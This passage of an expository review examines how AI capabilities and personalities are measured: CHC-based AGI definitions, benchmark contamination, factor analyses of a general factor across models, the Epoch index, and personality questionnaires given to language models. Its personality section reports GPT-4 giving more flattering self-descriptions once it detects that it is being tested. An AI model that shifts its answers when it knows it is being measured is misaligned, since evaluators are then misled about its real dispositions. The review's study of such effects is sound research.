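- perception, which extracts information from the environment;
- generation, which produces speech, text and actions;
- attention, which selects what to focus on;
- learning, which acquires new knowledge and skills;
- memory, which stores and retrieves information over time;
- reasoning, which draws valid conclusions;
- metacognition, which monitors and controls one's own thinking;
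- executive functions, which include planning, inhibition and mental flexibility.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that require several basic faculties to work together. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because they regard it as only partly cognitive, since it also depends on hardware and networks. They still want evaluators to measure it everywhere.

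Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, varying in format and difficulty. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

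Burnell and colleagues don't add up the percentages or set a score at which a system becomes AGI. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, while one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real-world settings. Even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

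Most people would not beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do so (½ to the tenth power). The true share is larger because human abilities correlate positively.

The percentiles also bring back the problem of shared abilities. Suppose a learning test has ten easy questions, which everybody answers correctly, and ten hard ones, of which the median person answers four correctly. The median score is 14. A system that misses half the easy questions but gets all the hard ones scores 15, above the median, despite failing at things that every person in the sample can do. Burnell and colleagues insist on including tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, but a single percentile per faculty can hide failures on those tasks. Evaluators could catch these failures by reporting the easy tasks separately.

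Their paper profiles only hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in the available tests, which DeepMind asked the public to help fill. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition on Kaggle, a data-science contest platform, to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The competition offered $200,000 in prizes and accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June. New tests would be used in the first stage of the protocol, but the second stage still requires a representative human sample for each test.

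### Questions the machine has already seen

Hendrycks and colleagues base several of their thresholds on public datasets, such as GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems. A model may have been trained on the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes train on material very close to the tests, and recommend that evaluators rephrase the questions or use similar but distinct ones. They usually treat a good score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they keep their own sets of Raven's matrices private. Burnell and colleagues prefer private test sets throughout, with an independent third party auditing both the tasks and the results.

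Private questions prevent a model from memorising answers, but it can still practise on similar ones. The student who trained himself to recall 82 digits benefited from practice even though he had never seen the digits on his next test. A developer could generate a million new matrices and train a model on them, and its score on a secret set would then reflect that practice. To find out whether the model reasons well in general, evaluators would have to test it on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. Burnell and colleagues' demand for varied formats helps, as long as developers can't anticipate all the formats.

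### Can tools replace memory?

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage, yet people used such models on projects that lasted for weeks. They could do so by putting the relevant documents into the prompt again, or by letting the model search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". Long prompts are expensive, overload the model's attention and don't scale to weeks of accumulated experience, they argue, while a search tool retrieves facts without giving the model a lasting, updatable memory of its own. Their storage tests therefore start a new session and exclude external tools. (They aren't hostile to tools everywhere, since their current-affairs questions allow web search.)

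Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools. They point out that developers often don't disclose how a system works, that its parts may be inseparable, and that a stripped-down model is a poor guide to how the product will behave. They acknowledge that if a system can look up historical events on the internet, a history quiz measures its ability to search rather than its memory. At a minimum, they require that people in the comparison group get the same tools.

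An assistant might write notes about each user to a file and read them at the start of every conversation. Under Burnell and colleagues' approach, the file is part of the system, and an examiner measures only how well the assistant remembers. Under the other definition, the examiner must first decide whether the file is an external tool, and that decision can change the score by up to ten points. It makes sense to include the file when measuring what the assistant can do for its users, but a researcher who wants to know whether the underlying model can learn from experience has more reason to exclude it.

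### Is CHC theory incompatible with language models?

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) argues that all such efforts rest on a category error. Reddy tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on four CHC abilities. He scored each answer twice, first by checking whether it exactly matched the expected text and then by having a language model judge whether it contained the right idea. Over 1,800 answers, the two scores correlated at only 0.175.

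The oddest results concern acquired knowledge. All eight models in the results table got 100 per cent by exact matching, while the judge gave them between 25 and 62 per cent. Reddy calculates the probability that eight models would all get perfect scores on a 50-question test by chance:

(1/2⁵⁰)⁸ ≈ 10⁻¹²⁰

He takes this as a reductio ad absurdum of measuring machines with human tests.

The arithmetic is correct, but it treats each of the 400 answers as an independent coin flip, and GPT-5 does not guess at random when asked for the capital of France. If each model had a 99.9 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, the probability of 400 correct answers would be 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67 per cent. The calculation rules out random guessing, but it is not evidence against CHC theory.

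The conflict with the judge's scores remains, but a fault in the scoring is a more likely explanation than a mismatch between kinds of mind. A program that marked every knowledge answer as correct would produce this pattern. Reddy's own example also suggests a scoring fault. It is meant to explain perfect scores, but the model in it answers "Paris" in a longer sentence and gets zero for exact matching. The abstract also gives exact-match accuracy on these questions as both near zero and 100 per cent.

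The IQ scores also have problems. The judge rated GPT-5 above Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities, but the paper reports an IQ of 100.0 for GPT-5 and 121.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four of the eight IQs are exactly 85, 100 or 115, which are the human mean and one standard deviation either side of it. These figures need an explanation before anyone draws conclusions from them.

Reddy is right that exact matching penalises models for wordy answers. A scoring program should accept "The capital of France is Paris", as a human examiner would. He also argues that comparing people with language models is meaningless, because people have narrow working memories and forget things, while a model processes its whole prompt in parallel. But Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system accomplishes, not how. We can test whether a system can plan a trip whatever its architecture, though the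 difference in architecture makes it risky to assume that a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person.

### The same test with different difficulties

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) provide better evidence on that risk in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Their benchmark, NeuroCognition, adapts three tests that psychologists use to examine particular mental functions, each in text and image versions. They tested ten models on it: GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, two versions of Grok, two of GLM and one of Qwen.

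One test is Raven's matrices. In the text version, strings of characters replace the pictures, and the rule might be that each string is two characters longer than the one before.

In the spatial working memory test, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token. Once found, the token moves to a box that has not yet held it, and the game continues until it has been in every box. The score is

(tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

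where avoidable errors include reopening a box that the player already knows to be empty. A player who finds 6 of 8 tokens and makes 10 avoidable errors in 40 guesses gets 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

The third test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and after five correct matches in a row the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses taken, so a player who needs six guesses scores 5/6, or 0.83. The eleven human players averaged 0.78.

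With text, the best models matched or exceeded the human range on all three tests, but they did much worse with images. On the box test, GPT-5 scored 0.631 with images alone and 0.989 when the researchers added text. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical runs, so a single run would have been a very unreliable measure of its performance. People's scores on the box test did not differ significantly between text and images. On the matrices, people did far better with pictures (81 per cent correct, in an earlier study) than with strings (about 44 per cent).

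Hints about which patterns to look for made no significant difference on the matrices. When Haznitrama and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in four models, the models did better on the multiple-choice text version, perhaps because long deliberation gave them more chances to be misled by the wrong options.

Adapting the box test for language models also changed what it measures. Since a model keeps nothing between calls, the researchers gave it the full history of its moves each time. When they gave people the same history, the average human score rose from 0.900 to 0.981, and the players blamed their earlier errors on forgetting. The original test therefore largely measures how well people remember which boxes they have opened, which the models never had to do. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to maintain information while models struggle to manipulate it.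 But the best models manipulated the same information well when they received it as text, so part of their difficulty may have been reading the pictures.

Card sorting results also depend heavily on how the test is set up. Hendrycks and colleagues use card sorting for one point of their reasoning score, and GPT-5 failed to earn it. But in NeuroCognition, more models reached the human range on card sorting than on any other test.

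Only eleven people took the box and card tests and only nine took the text matrices, nearly all of them in their twenties. This is far from the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues ask for. Even so, the players largely agreed about which versions were harder, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of people. The correlation with the human ordering was about as high for GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79), but near zero or negative for the other eight models.

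Those eight could reach a human-level average even if their strengths and weaknesses were the reverse of people's. This is a failure of measurement invariance, and it is more specific than the incompatibility Reddy claims because it affects only some models. The scores still show which tasks a model can do. But for most of these models, they can't be used to predict performance on untested tasks, as psychologists do with a few test results from a person.

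## Do AI systems have a general factor of intelligence?

AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate with one another, as human abilities do, and usually more strongly. A single factor often accounts for two thirds or more of the variance between models, compared with 35 to 50 per cent for g in people. AI systems therefore have a general factor in the statistical sense. Its cause is much less clear, and a large part of it may be that newer and bigger models are better at almost everything.

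### How to extract a factor

Suppose a researcher gives three tests to many AI models, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.64. The researcher first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most across the models, known as the first principal component. Here the correlations are all equal, so the best weights are equal too. The component has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.64 = 2.28, and its share of the total is

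(1 + 2 × 0.64) / 3 = 76%

Factor analysis differs slightly because it separates the variance that the tests share from the variance specific to each test. In the same data, a single factor with loadings of 0.8 reproduces the correlations, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This factor accounts for 64 per cent of the total variance and 100 per cent of the shared variance. The same data could therefore yield a headline figure of 64, 76 or 100 per cent, and researchers report all three kinds.

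Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. In a common method called parallel analysis, they generate random tables the same size as the real one and keep only the factors that explain more variance than the corresponding factors from the random tables.

None of these calculations depends on why the tests correlate. If a model's release date correlates at 0.8 with each test, and the tests have nothing else in common, they will still correlate with each other at 0.64, and the factor will simply reflect release date. Independent skills can also produce a factor. If three tests each draw on 100 of 150 independent skills, and each pair shares 50, the tests correlate at 0.5. The first component then holds 67 per cent of the variance, and one factor reproduces the correlations perfectly, even though no skill matters for all three tests.

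### What the analyses found

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and three co-authors ran the first factor analysis of language models. Across 29 models, they found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, rather than a single general factor. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the fit to the data was below the usual standard in social science, which Burnell and his co-authors expected with so few language models.

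In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They tried to group twelve tests into abilities from CHC theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They did get one with a general factor plus a narrower factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. This is some evidence against assuming that CHC theory's groupings carry over to AI, although the study used only twelve tests.

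Several larger or more recent analyses followed. Kearns used 4,395 models from a later version of the same leaderboard. Haznitrama and colleagues, who built the NeuroCognition benchmark, also analysed the scores of 156 models on ten existing benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for changes over time. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a snapshot of a commercial leaderboard from July 2026.

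| Analysis | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Share held by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and co-authors, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of total variance (principal component) |
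| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 74.5% of shared variance (if three are extracted) |

Nearly all of these analyses agree that one factor dominates, but they disagree about how many others there are. Sample size is part of the reason, since parallel analysis can detect small factors among thousands of models that it would miss among 96. The rule for deciding how many factors to keep also matters. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Zhu, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) used more lenient rules and found eight factors in data from 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number of factors is therefore not a reliable count of the separate abilities inside a model. The paper describes the analogy between models and human test-takers as mathematical rather than cognitive.

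### Did g rise and fall?

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

The "rise and fall" in his title refers to the first component's share of the variance, not to the models' scores, which rose throughout. On four of the benchmarks, the share was 79 per cent for three models from before March 2023 and 92 per cent for eight from the following year. On all five, it was 92 per cent for seven models from that same year and 77 per cent for seven from April to September 2024.

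Krakauer's explanation is that AI companies at first all improved their models by making them larger and training them on more data, so the models differed mainly in size and amount of training data. Later the companies began to specialise, for example in programming or in long chains of reasoning, and a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another less well.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The fall corresponds to a drop in the average correlation from about 0.90 to 0.71. With only seven models, a measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.45 to 0.99, so the drop could easily be due to chance. It could also be a ceiling effect, because average scores rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, and when most models do well on a test, the differences between them are smaller and noisier. Parallel analysis did not support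 a second factor in either period. Krakauer calls his conclusions provisional because of the small sample.

He also argues that the general component hides trade-offs, in which models improve in one area at the expense of another. When he removed the component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the first component makes correlations negative automatically. If k tests correlate equally, what remains correlates at

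−1 / (k − 1)

which is −0.25 for five tests. The reason is that each model's remaining scores add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. The average is therefore no evidence of a trade-off. Some individual pairs do depart from this pattern, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, which still correlated at 0.59. When Krakauer instead removed the effect of release date, all ten correlations stayed positive and averaged 0.71.

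### What could produce the factor?

Psychologists have argued about the cause of g for over a century. One view is that a common cause affects all abilities. Charles Spearman, who discovered the factor in 1904, thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers proposed processing speed, working memory or a network of brain regions. A second view is that the tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, as in the example with 150 skills. A third view, called mutualism, is that separate abilities strengthen one another as a person develops. All three predict positive correlations between tests, so finding such correlations does not show which view is correct.

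With AI, researchers can directly observe one possible common cause, a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Size accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in models' scores on the main factor in Kearns's data and 25 per cent in Ilić and Gignac's.

Companies mostly keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so Zhu used release date instead, which accounted for about half of the variance. Age would have a similar effect if we tested all the pupils in a school together. The fifteen-year-olds would do better than the five-year-olds at arithmetic, vocabulary and drawing, so a large general factor would appear, mostly because of age. This is why intelligence tests compare children with others of the same age.

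Krakauer and Zhu made similar corrections. In Krakauer's data, removing the trend over time reduced the first component's share from 90 to 77 per cent. In Zhu's, the first factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the true change could have been anything from a small rise to a drop of 33 points. A dominant factor remained in both cases. The correction may remove too much, because newer models are often better for real reasons, such as improved training methods.

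Zhu also tried to predict models' scores on benchmarks of economically useful work, such as professional tasks and customer service. Release date and scale alone explained 46 per cent of the variance, while the average of a model's other benchmark scores explained 77 per cent. The general factor therefore contains a good deal of information beyond a model's release date and scale.

Some of that information may come from overlap between the benchmarks. Almost all of them require a model to read a question and answer in the right format, and several test mathematics or programming. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their 75 per cent factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Models' average scores on their own three tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, but scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09, so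 a more varied set of tests might yield a weaker factor. However, they tested only ten models, so the true correlation for the matrices could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores correlate without any shared mechanism. But a general factor describes differences between models, so training data can produce one only if models differ in how much of it they have absorbed, or in its quality. A model trained on more of the internet will have learned more history and more chemistry, so it will score higher in both. Companies could create a similar pattern by working hard to improve their results on well-known benchmarks.

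Many models are also closely related. The leaderboard that Kearns used had thousands of entries but only 64 distinct architectures. A model and its modified copies are not independent cases, so counting them separately makes a sample look more informative than it is. But this duplication does not seem to explain the general factor. When Zhu kept only one version of each model, the first factor's share of the shared variance rose to 90 per cent.

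Mutualism might also apply to AI. A model that gets better at reading could learn more mathematics from the same textbook, which might in turn help it with physics. The analyses in the table can't test this because they compare finished models. Researchers would have to follow individual models through training.

### Separating capability from size

Kearns argues that the usual factor model doesn't separate an AI system's capability from its size, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" that does. His data are scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that were difficult for earlier language models. One task is to detect sarcasm, and another is to keep track of objects as people swap them.

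The method has two parts. First, it lets each capability depend on size:

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

The remainder is how much more or less capable a model is than its size would suggest. Second, it replaces the usual straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − b)))

Here c is the score from random guessing, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The curve levels off, whereas a straight line would predict scores above 100 per cent for a strong enough model.

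The ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory and was a proxy for size.

His own results don't support this conclusion very well. He also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. So the curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. The three new factors also still rise with size. Finding several factors doesn't rule out a general one either, since CHC theory places g above the broad abilities because they correlate.

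In a simpler and more informative calculation in the same thesis, Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, and the average correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If all the correlations were equal, the first component's share of the variance would fall from about 66 to 51 per cent. Size explains some of the correlation between tasks, but models of the same size still differ in how well they perform across the tasks in general.

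Kearns also tested whether his method could predict performance on an unseen task. He held out each task in turn, fitted the prediction on the lowest 80 per cent of scores, and predicted the highest 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method that uses principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The advantage over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of it came from one task, on working out when events happened. He did not run this test on the ordinary factor model, so there is no evidence that his method predicts better than that model does. Its demonstrated advantage over the factor model is in fit. Including size improved the fit on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, but made it slightly worse on other measures.

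### Serpico and Frixione's warning

*Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (Serpico and Frixione, 2018) predates factor analyses of language models. It argues that AGI researchers cannot safely rely on the psychometric concept of general intelligence, because "g" has two meanings. Serpico and Frixione accept psychometric g, the statistical summary of the correlations between tests. They consider the evidence poor for neurocognitive g, a brain mechanism that would cause those correlations, because links between g and features of the brain are often weak and hard to replicate, and mutualism can explain the correlations without such a mechanism.

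Researchers who only want a machine to behave intelligently can use psychometric g to help evaluate it, but those who want to copy the mechanisms of human intelligence would need neurocognitive g to exist. Serpico and Frixione doubt that it does, so they warn that building a single general-purpose mechanism may be the wrong strategy. They give the approach of Pei Wang, who designed NARS, as an example.

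The later data support their distinction. Language models show a stronger general factor than people do, yet nobody built a component for general intelligence into them. Differences in size, data and training are enough to make some models better than others at all kinds of tasks. An engineer looking for the part of a model that causes the general factor might be looking for something that doesn't exist.

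Their doubts about general-purpose mechanisms have held up less well. Developers of language models apply one learning procedure, predicting the next token, to text on every subject, and the resulting systems are far more versatile than earlier collections of special-purpose programs. The evidence for this is the range of tasks that a single model can do. The factor analyses don't add to it, because all the models in these samples learned by essentially the same procedure, which therefore can't explain the differences between them. Since language models don't copy the human mind, their success reveals little about whether human intelligence has a general mechanism.

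### What a single score can be used for

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale. The index uses item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

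This makes it possible to compare models that have taken different tests. For example, assume the curve from Kearns's method has no guessing (c = 0) and a steepness of 1. Model A scores 73 per cent on a medium test, so its ability is 1 unit above the test's difficulty. Model B scores 88 per cent on the same test, so its ability is 2 units above. Model B also scores 50 per cent on a hard test, so that test's difficulty equals B's ability. Since A's ability is 1 unit below B's, we can predict that A would score about 27 per cent on the hard test, even though A hasn't taken it.

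The prediction works only if a single dimension, the general factor, roughly describes a model's ability. If models that were good at mathematics were often bad at programming, they could not be sensibly ranked on a single scale. Because benchmark scores correlate strongly, researchers can use the index to compare models from different years, estimate missing scores and track overall progress. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rose linearly over time, although their method does not use dates.

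The ranking also depends only moderately on which benchmarks go into it. *Messier* (2026) fits a one-dimensional scale to a different mix of benchmarks and reports a rank correlation of 0.84 with the Epoch index across 74 models. Krakauer cites a study that found closer agreement in people, with g factors from different test batteries correlating at over 0.95.

A single score is less useful for choosing between models released at about the same time, where differences in their profiles matter more. When Zhu predicted results on benchmarks of economically useful work, three factors explained 81 per cent of the variance, compared with 77 per cent for the average score. The gain is small, and it reversed with some other prediction methods, but it suggests that buyers should look at individual benchmarks as well.

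The Epoch index's units also have no meaning outside the index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with the approach of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model by how long skilled people take to do the tasks it can complete. A ten-point lead on the Epoch index doesn't correspond to any number of hours or jobs.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is general in the everyday sense. Factor analysis can miss an ability that every model lacks, just as it can miss one that every person has. A model could have the highest score on the index with no long-term memory storage, an ability on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero under the CHC-based definition of AGI. Gignac and Szodorai's proposal to define AGI as shared variance across AI systems has the same problem. Even a population of very weak models could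 meet that definition, as long as the less weak ones were better at everything.

Developers trying to build a more general system can use the index to see that a new model is better overall, but not why. A gain of five points might come from more data, a larger model, longer reasoning or practice on similar questions. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one of these respects and compare their full profiles of scores.

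## What do personality questionnaires measure when a language model answers them?

A personality questionnaire has no right answers, so researchers can judge a model's scores only by whether they form the pattern that the theory of the trait predicts. The result depends on which respondents they compare. One model's scores can closely follow the many characters it plays, but when many models answer without a persona, their scores differ mostly because of a tendency to favour one end of the scale.

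### The strongest evidence for validity

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues made the best case so far that the scores are meaningful, in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) and its peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families.

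One model with one prompt is a single respondent, so the researchers varied the prompt to create more. Each prompt told the model to answer as a person described in a short biography, such as someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. They combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five versions of the answer scale, which gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent rated 419 statements, one per prompt. The researchers recorded the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than having it write an answer.

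The main questionnaire was the IPIP-NEO, a Big Five inventory with 300 statements. The simulated respondents also took the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and 11 scales for things that personality predicts in people, such as aggression and creativity. For convergent validity, scores for the same trait, such as extraversion, had to correlate across the two questionnaires. For discriminant validity, these correlations had to exceed the correlations between scales for different traits by at least 0.40 on average.

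| Model | Trained to follow instructions? | Average correlation of matching scales | Average lead over non-matching scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Yes | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 0.84 | 0.28 |
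| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Models that had not been trained to follow instructions gave unreliable answers. Cronbach's alpha for PaLM 62B, which has 62 billion parameters, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 across the scales. Flan-PaLM 62B, the same model after instruction training, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Among the instruction-trained models, larger ones mostly did better.

GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why the last column matters. Its matching scales correlated at 0.84, a high figure, but its non-matching scales also correlated at about 0.56 on average (ignoring the sign). So its simulated respondents differed partly in some general way that affected all five traits at once.

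Personality scores also correlated with other scales much as they do in people. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and at 0.73 with valuing conformity. But the same model filled in all the questionnaires. A model trained on millions of descriptions of people could reproduce these correlations because it has learned which characteristics go together. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the skills behind following instructions and understanding language also help models emulate personality.

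### Turning a trait up and down

In another experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues tried to set the traits directly. They collected 104 adjectives for high or low levels of the Big Five, such as "talkative" and "silent" for extraversion, and added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to get nine levels of each trait. They then gave the IPIP-NEO to 12 models prompted with these descriptions.

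In 11 of the 12 models, the average rank correlation between the prompted level and the measured score was at least 0.80. The size of the effect varied much more across models. On the scale of 1 to 5, moving the prompt from the lowest to the highest level raised Flan-PaLM 540B's median score by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, but Mistral 7B Instruct's by only 0.78.

Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. The small Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness score went from 2.37 to 4.12 when the researchers adjusted only that trait, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when they also set the other four. Scores for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still moved by at least 2.5 points on average.

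A model that agreed with everything could not produce these results, because 40 to 60 per cent of the IPIP-NEO statements for each trait are reverse-keyed. But the adjectives in the prompt mean nearly the same as some of the statements. A model told that it is extremely talkative needs little more than a good grasp of English to deny being quiet.

The prompted traits also appeared in social media posts that four of the models wrote under the same prompts. Software rated the personality expressed in the posts, and its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Since the same prompt shaped both the posts and the answers, we can't infer from this whether a model's ordinary self-report predicts its behaviour.

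### Early doubts

Other researchers were sceptical from the start. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, without personas, and compared the results with answers from just over a million people online. They calculated an "agree bias":

agree bias = average score on forward-keyed items − average score on reverse-keyed items

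where the reverse-keyed answers have already been flipped. A consistent respondent gets about 0, and one who ticks 5 throughout gets 5 − 1 = 4. People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 got 0.6 and the other two models about 1.5. GPT-4's value was higher than that of 89 per cent of people, so it was unusual but hardly inhuman.

Sühr and colleagues also gave the models 100 personas and the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire. Factor analysis of people's answers sorts the items into five groups that match the five traits. No model's answers showed this structure, even though alpha was as high as 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.92 for GPT-4. They conclude that these alphas can't count as evidence of reliability.

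GPT-4's poor fit statistics are less damning than they look, because a model with one factor per trait also fitted people's answers poorly. On a common index where 0.95 is the threshold for an acceptable fit, that model scored 0.79 for people and 0.78 for GPT-4. When the researchers divided each trait into its three narrower parts, the fit improved to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. A hundred completed questionnaires is also a small sample for analysing 60 items.

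A different problem emerged when Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied the number of questions in a prompt. They divided a 100-item questionnaire into batches of between 1 and 20 items and started a new conversation for each batch. With bigger batches, GPT-4 described itself more flatteringly:

| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
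|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Their explanation is that the model detects that it is taking a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all identified them as coming from a personality survey with over 90 per cent accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking one, its answers shifted about as much as with five items per prompt, even with only one question per prompt. This weakens a rival explanation, that the model just keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

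Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference. Rewording every item to mean its opposite reduced the shift from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations but didn't eliminate it, so a tendency to agree can't explain the whole effect.

GPT-4 scored either average or very high on conscientiousness depending on how many questions each prompt contained, even though the model itself had not changed.

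### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, work out how much of the difference between models is due to response bias. They write each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the scale's midpoint, θ is the respondent's trait level, b is its response bias and ε is noise. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A higher trait level raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a positive bias raises both.

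Let F be the respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R its average answer to the reverse-keyed ones, before anyone flips them. Ignoring noise, F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b. Solving for the two unknowns gives

estimated trait = m + (F − R) / 2

estimated bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

(On a 1–5 scale, the agree bias of Sühr and colleagues is F + R − 6, exactly twice this bias.)

Suppose model A answers 4 to every item on a 1–5 scale. F and R are both 4, so its estimated trait is 3 + 0 = 3, the midpoint, and its estimated bias is 4 − 3 = 1. Model B averages 3.8 on forward-keyed items and 2.6 on reverse-keyed ones, so its trait is 3 + 0.6 = 3.6 and its bias is 3.2 − 3 = 0.2. If p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the usual scoring method gives

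score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

The two models then score as follows:

| Reverse-keyed items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 3.72 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.6 |

If this were an extraversion scale, model A would seem more extraverted than model B on the all-forward version but less extraverted on the other two. Only the balanced version gives each model's estimated trait level. A researcher could therefore make either model look more extraverted by choosing which items to include, without changing either model's answers.

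### What 56 models had in common

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 models, 46 open-source and ten proprietary, and compared them with 20,993 people. Each model counted as one respondent, had no persona, answered every item in a new conversation and ran at temperature zero.

Their main test is the correlation between F and R across respondents. If respondents differ mostly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, so the correlation is negative. If they differ mostly in bias, F and R rise together.

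| Trait | All 56 models | The 51 models that varied their answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
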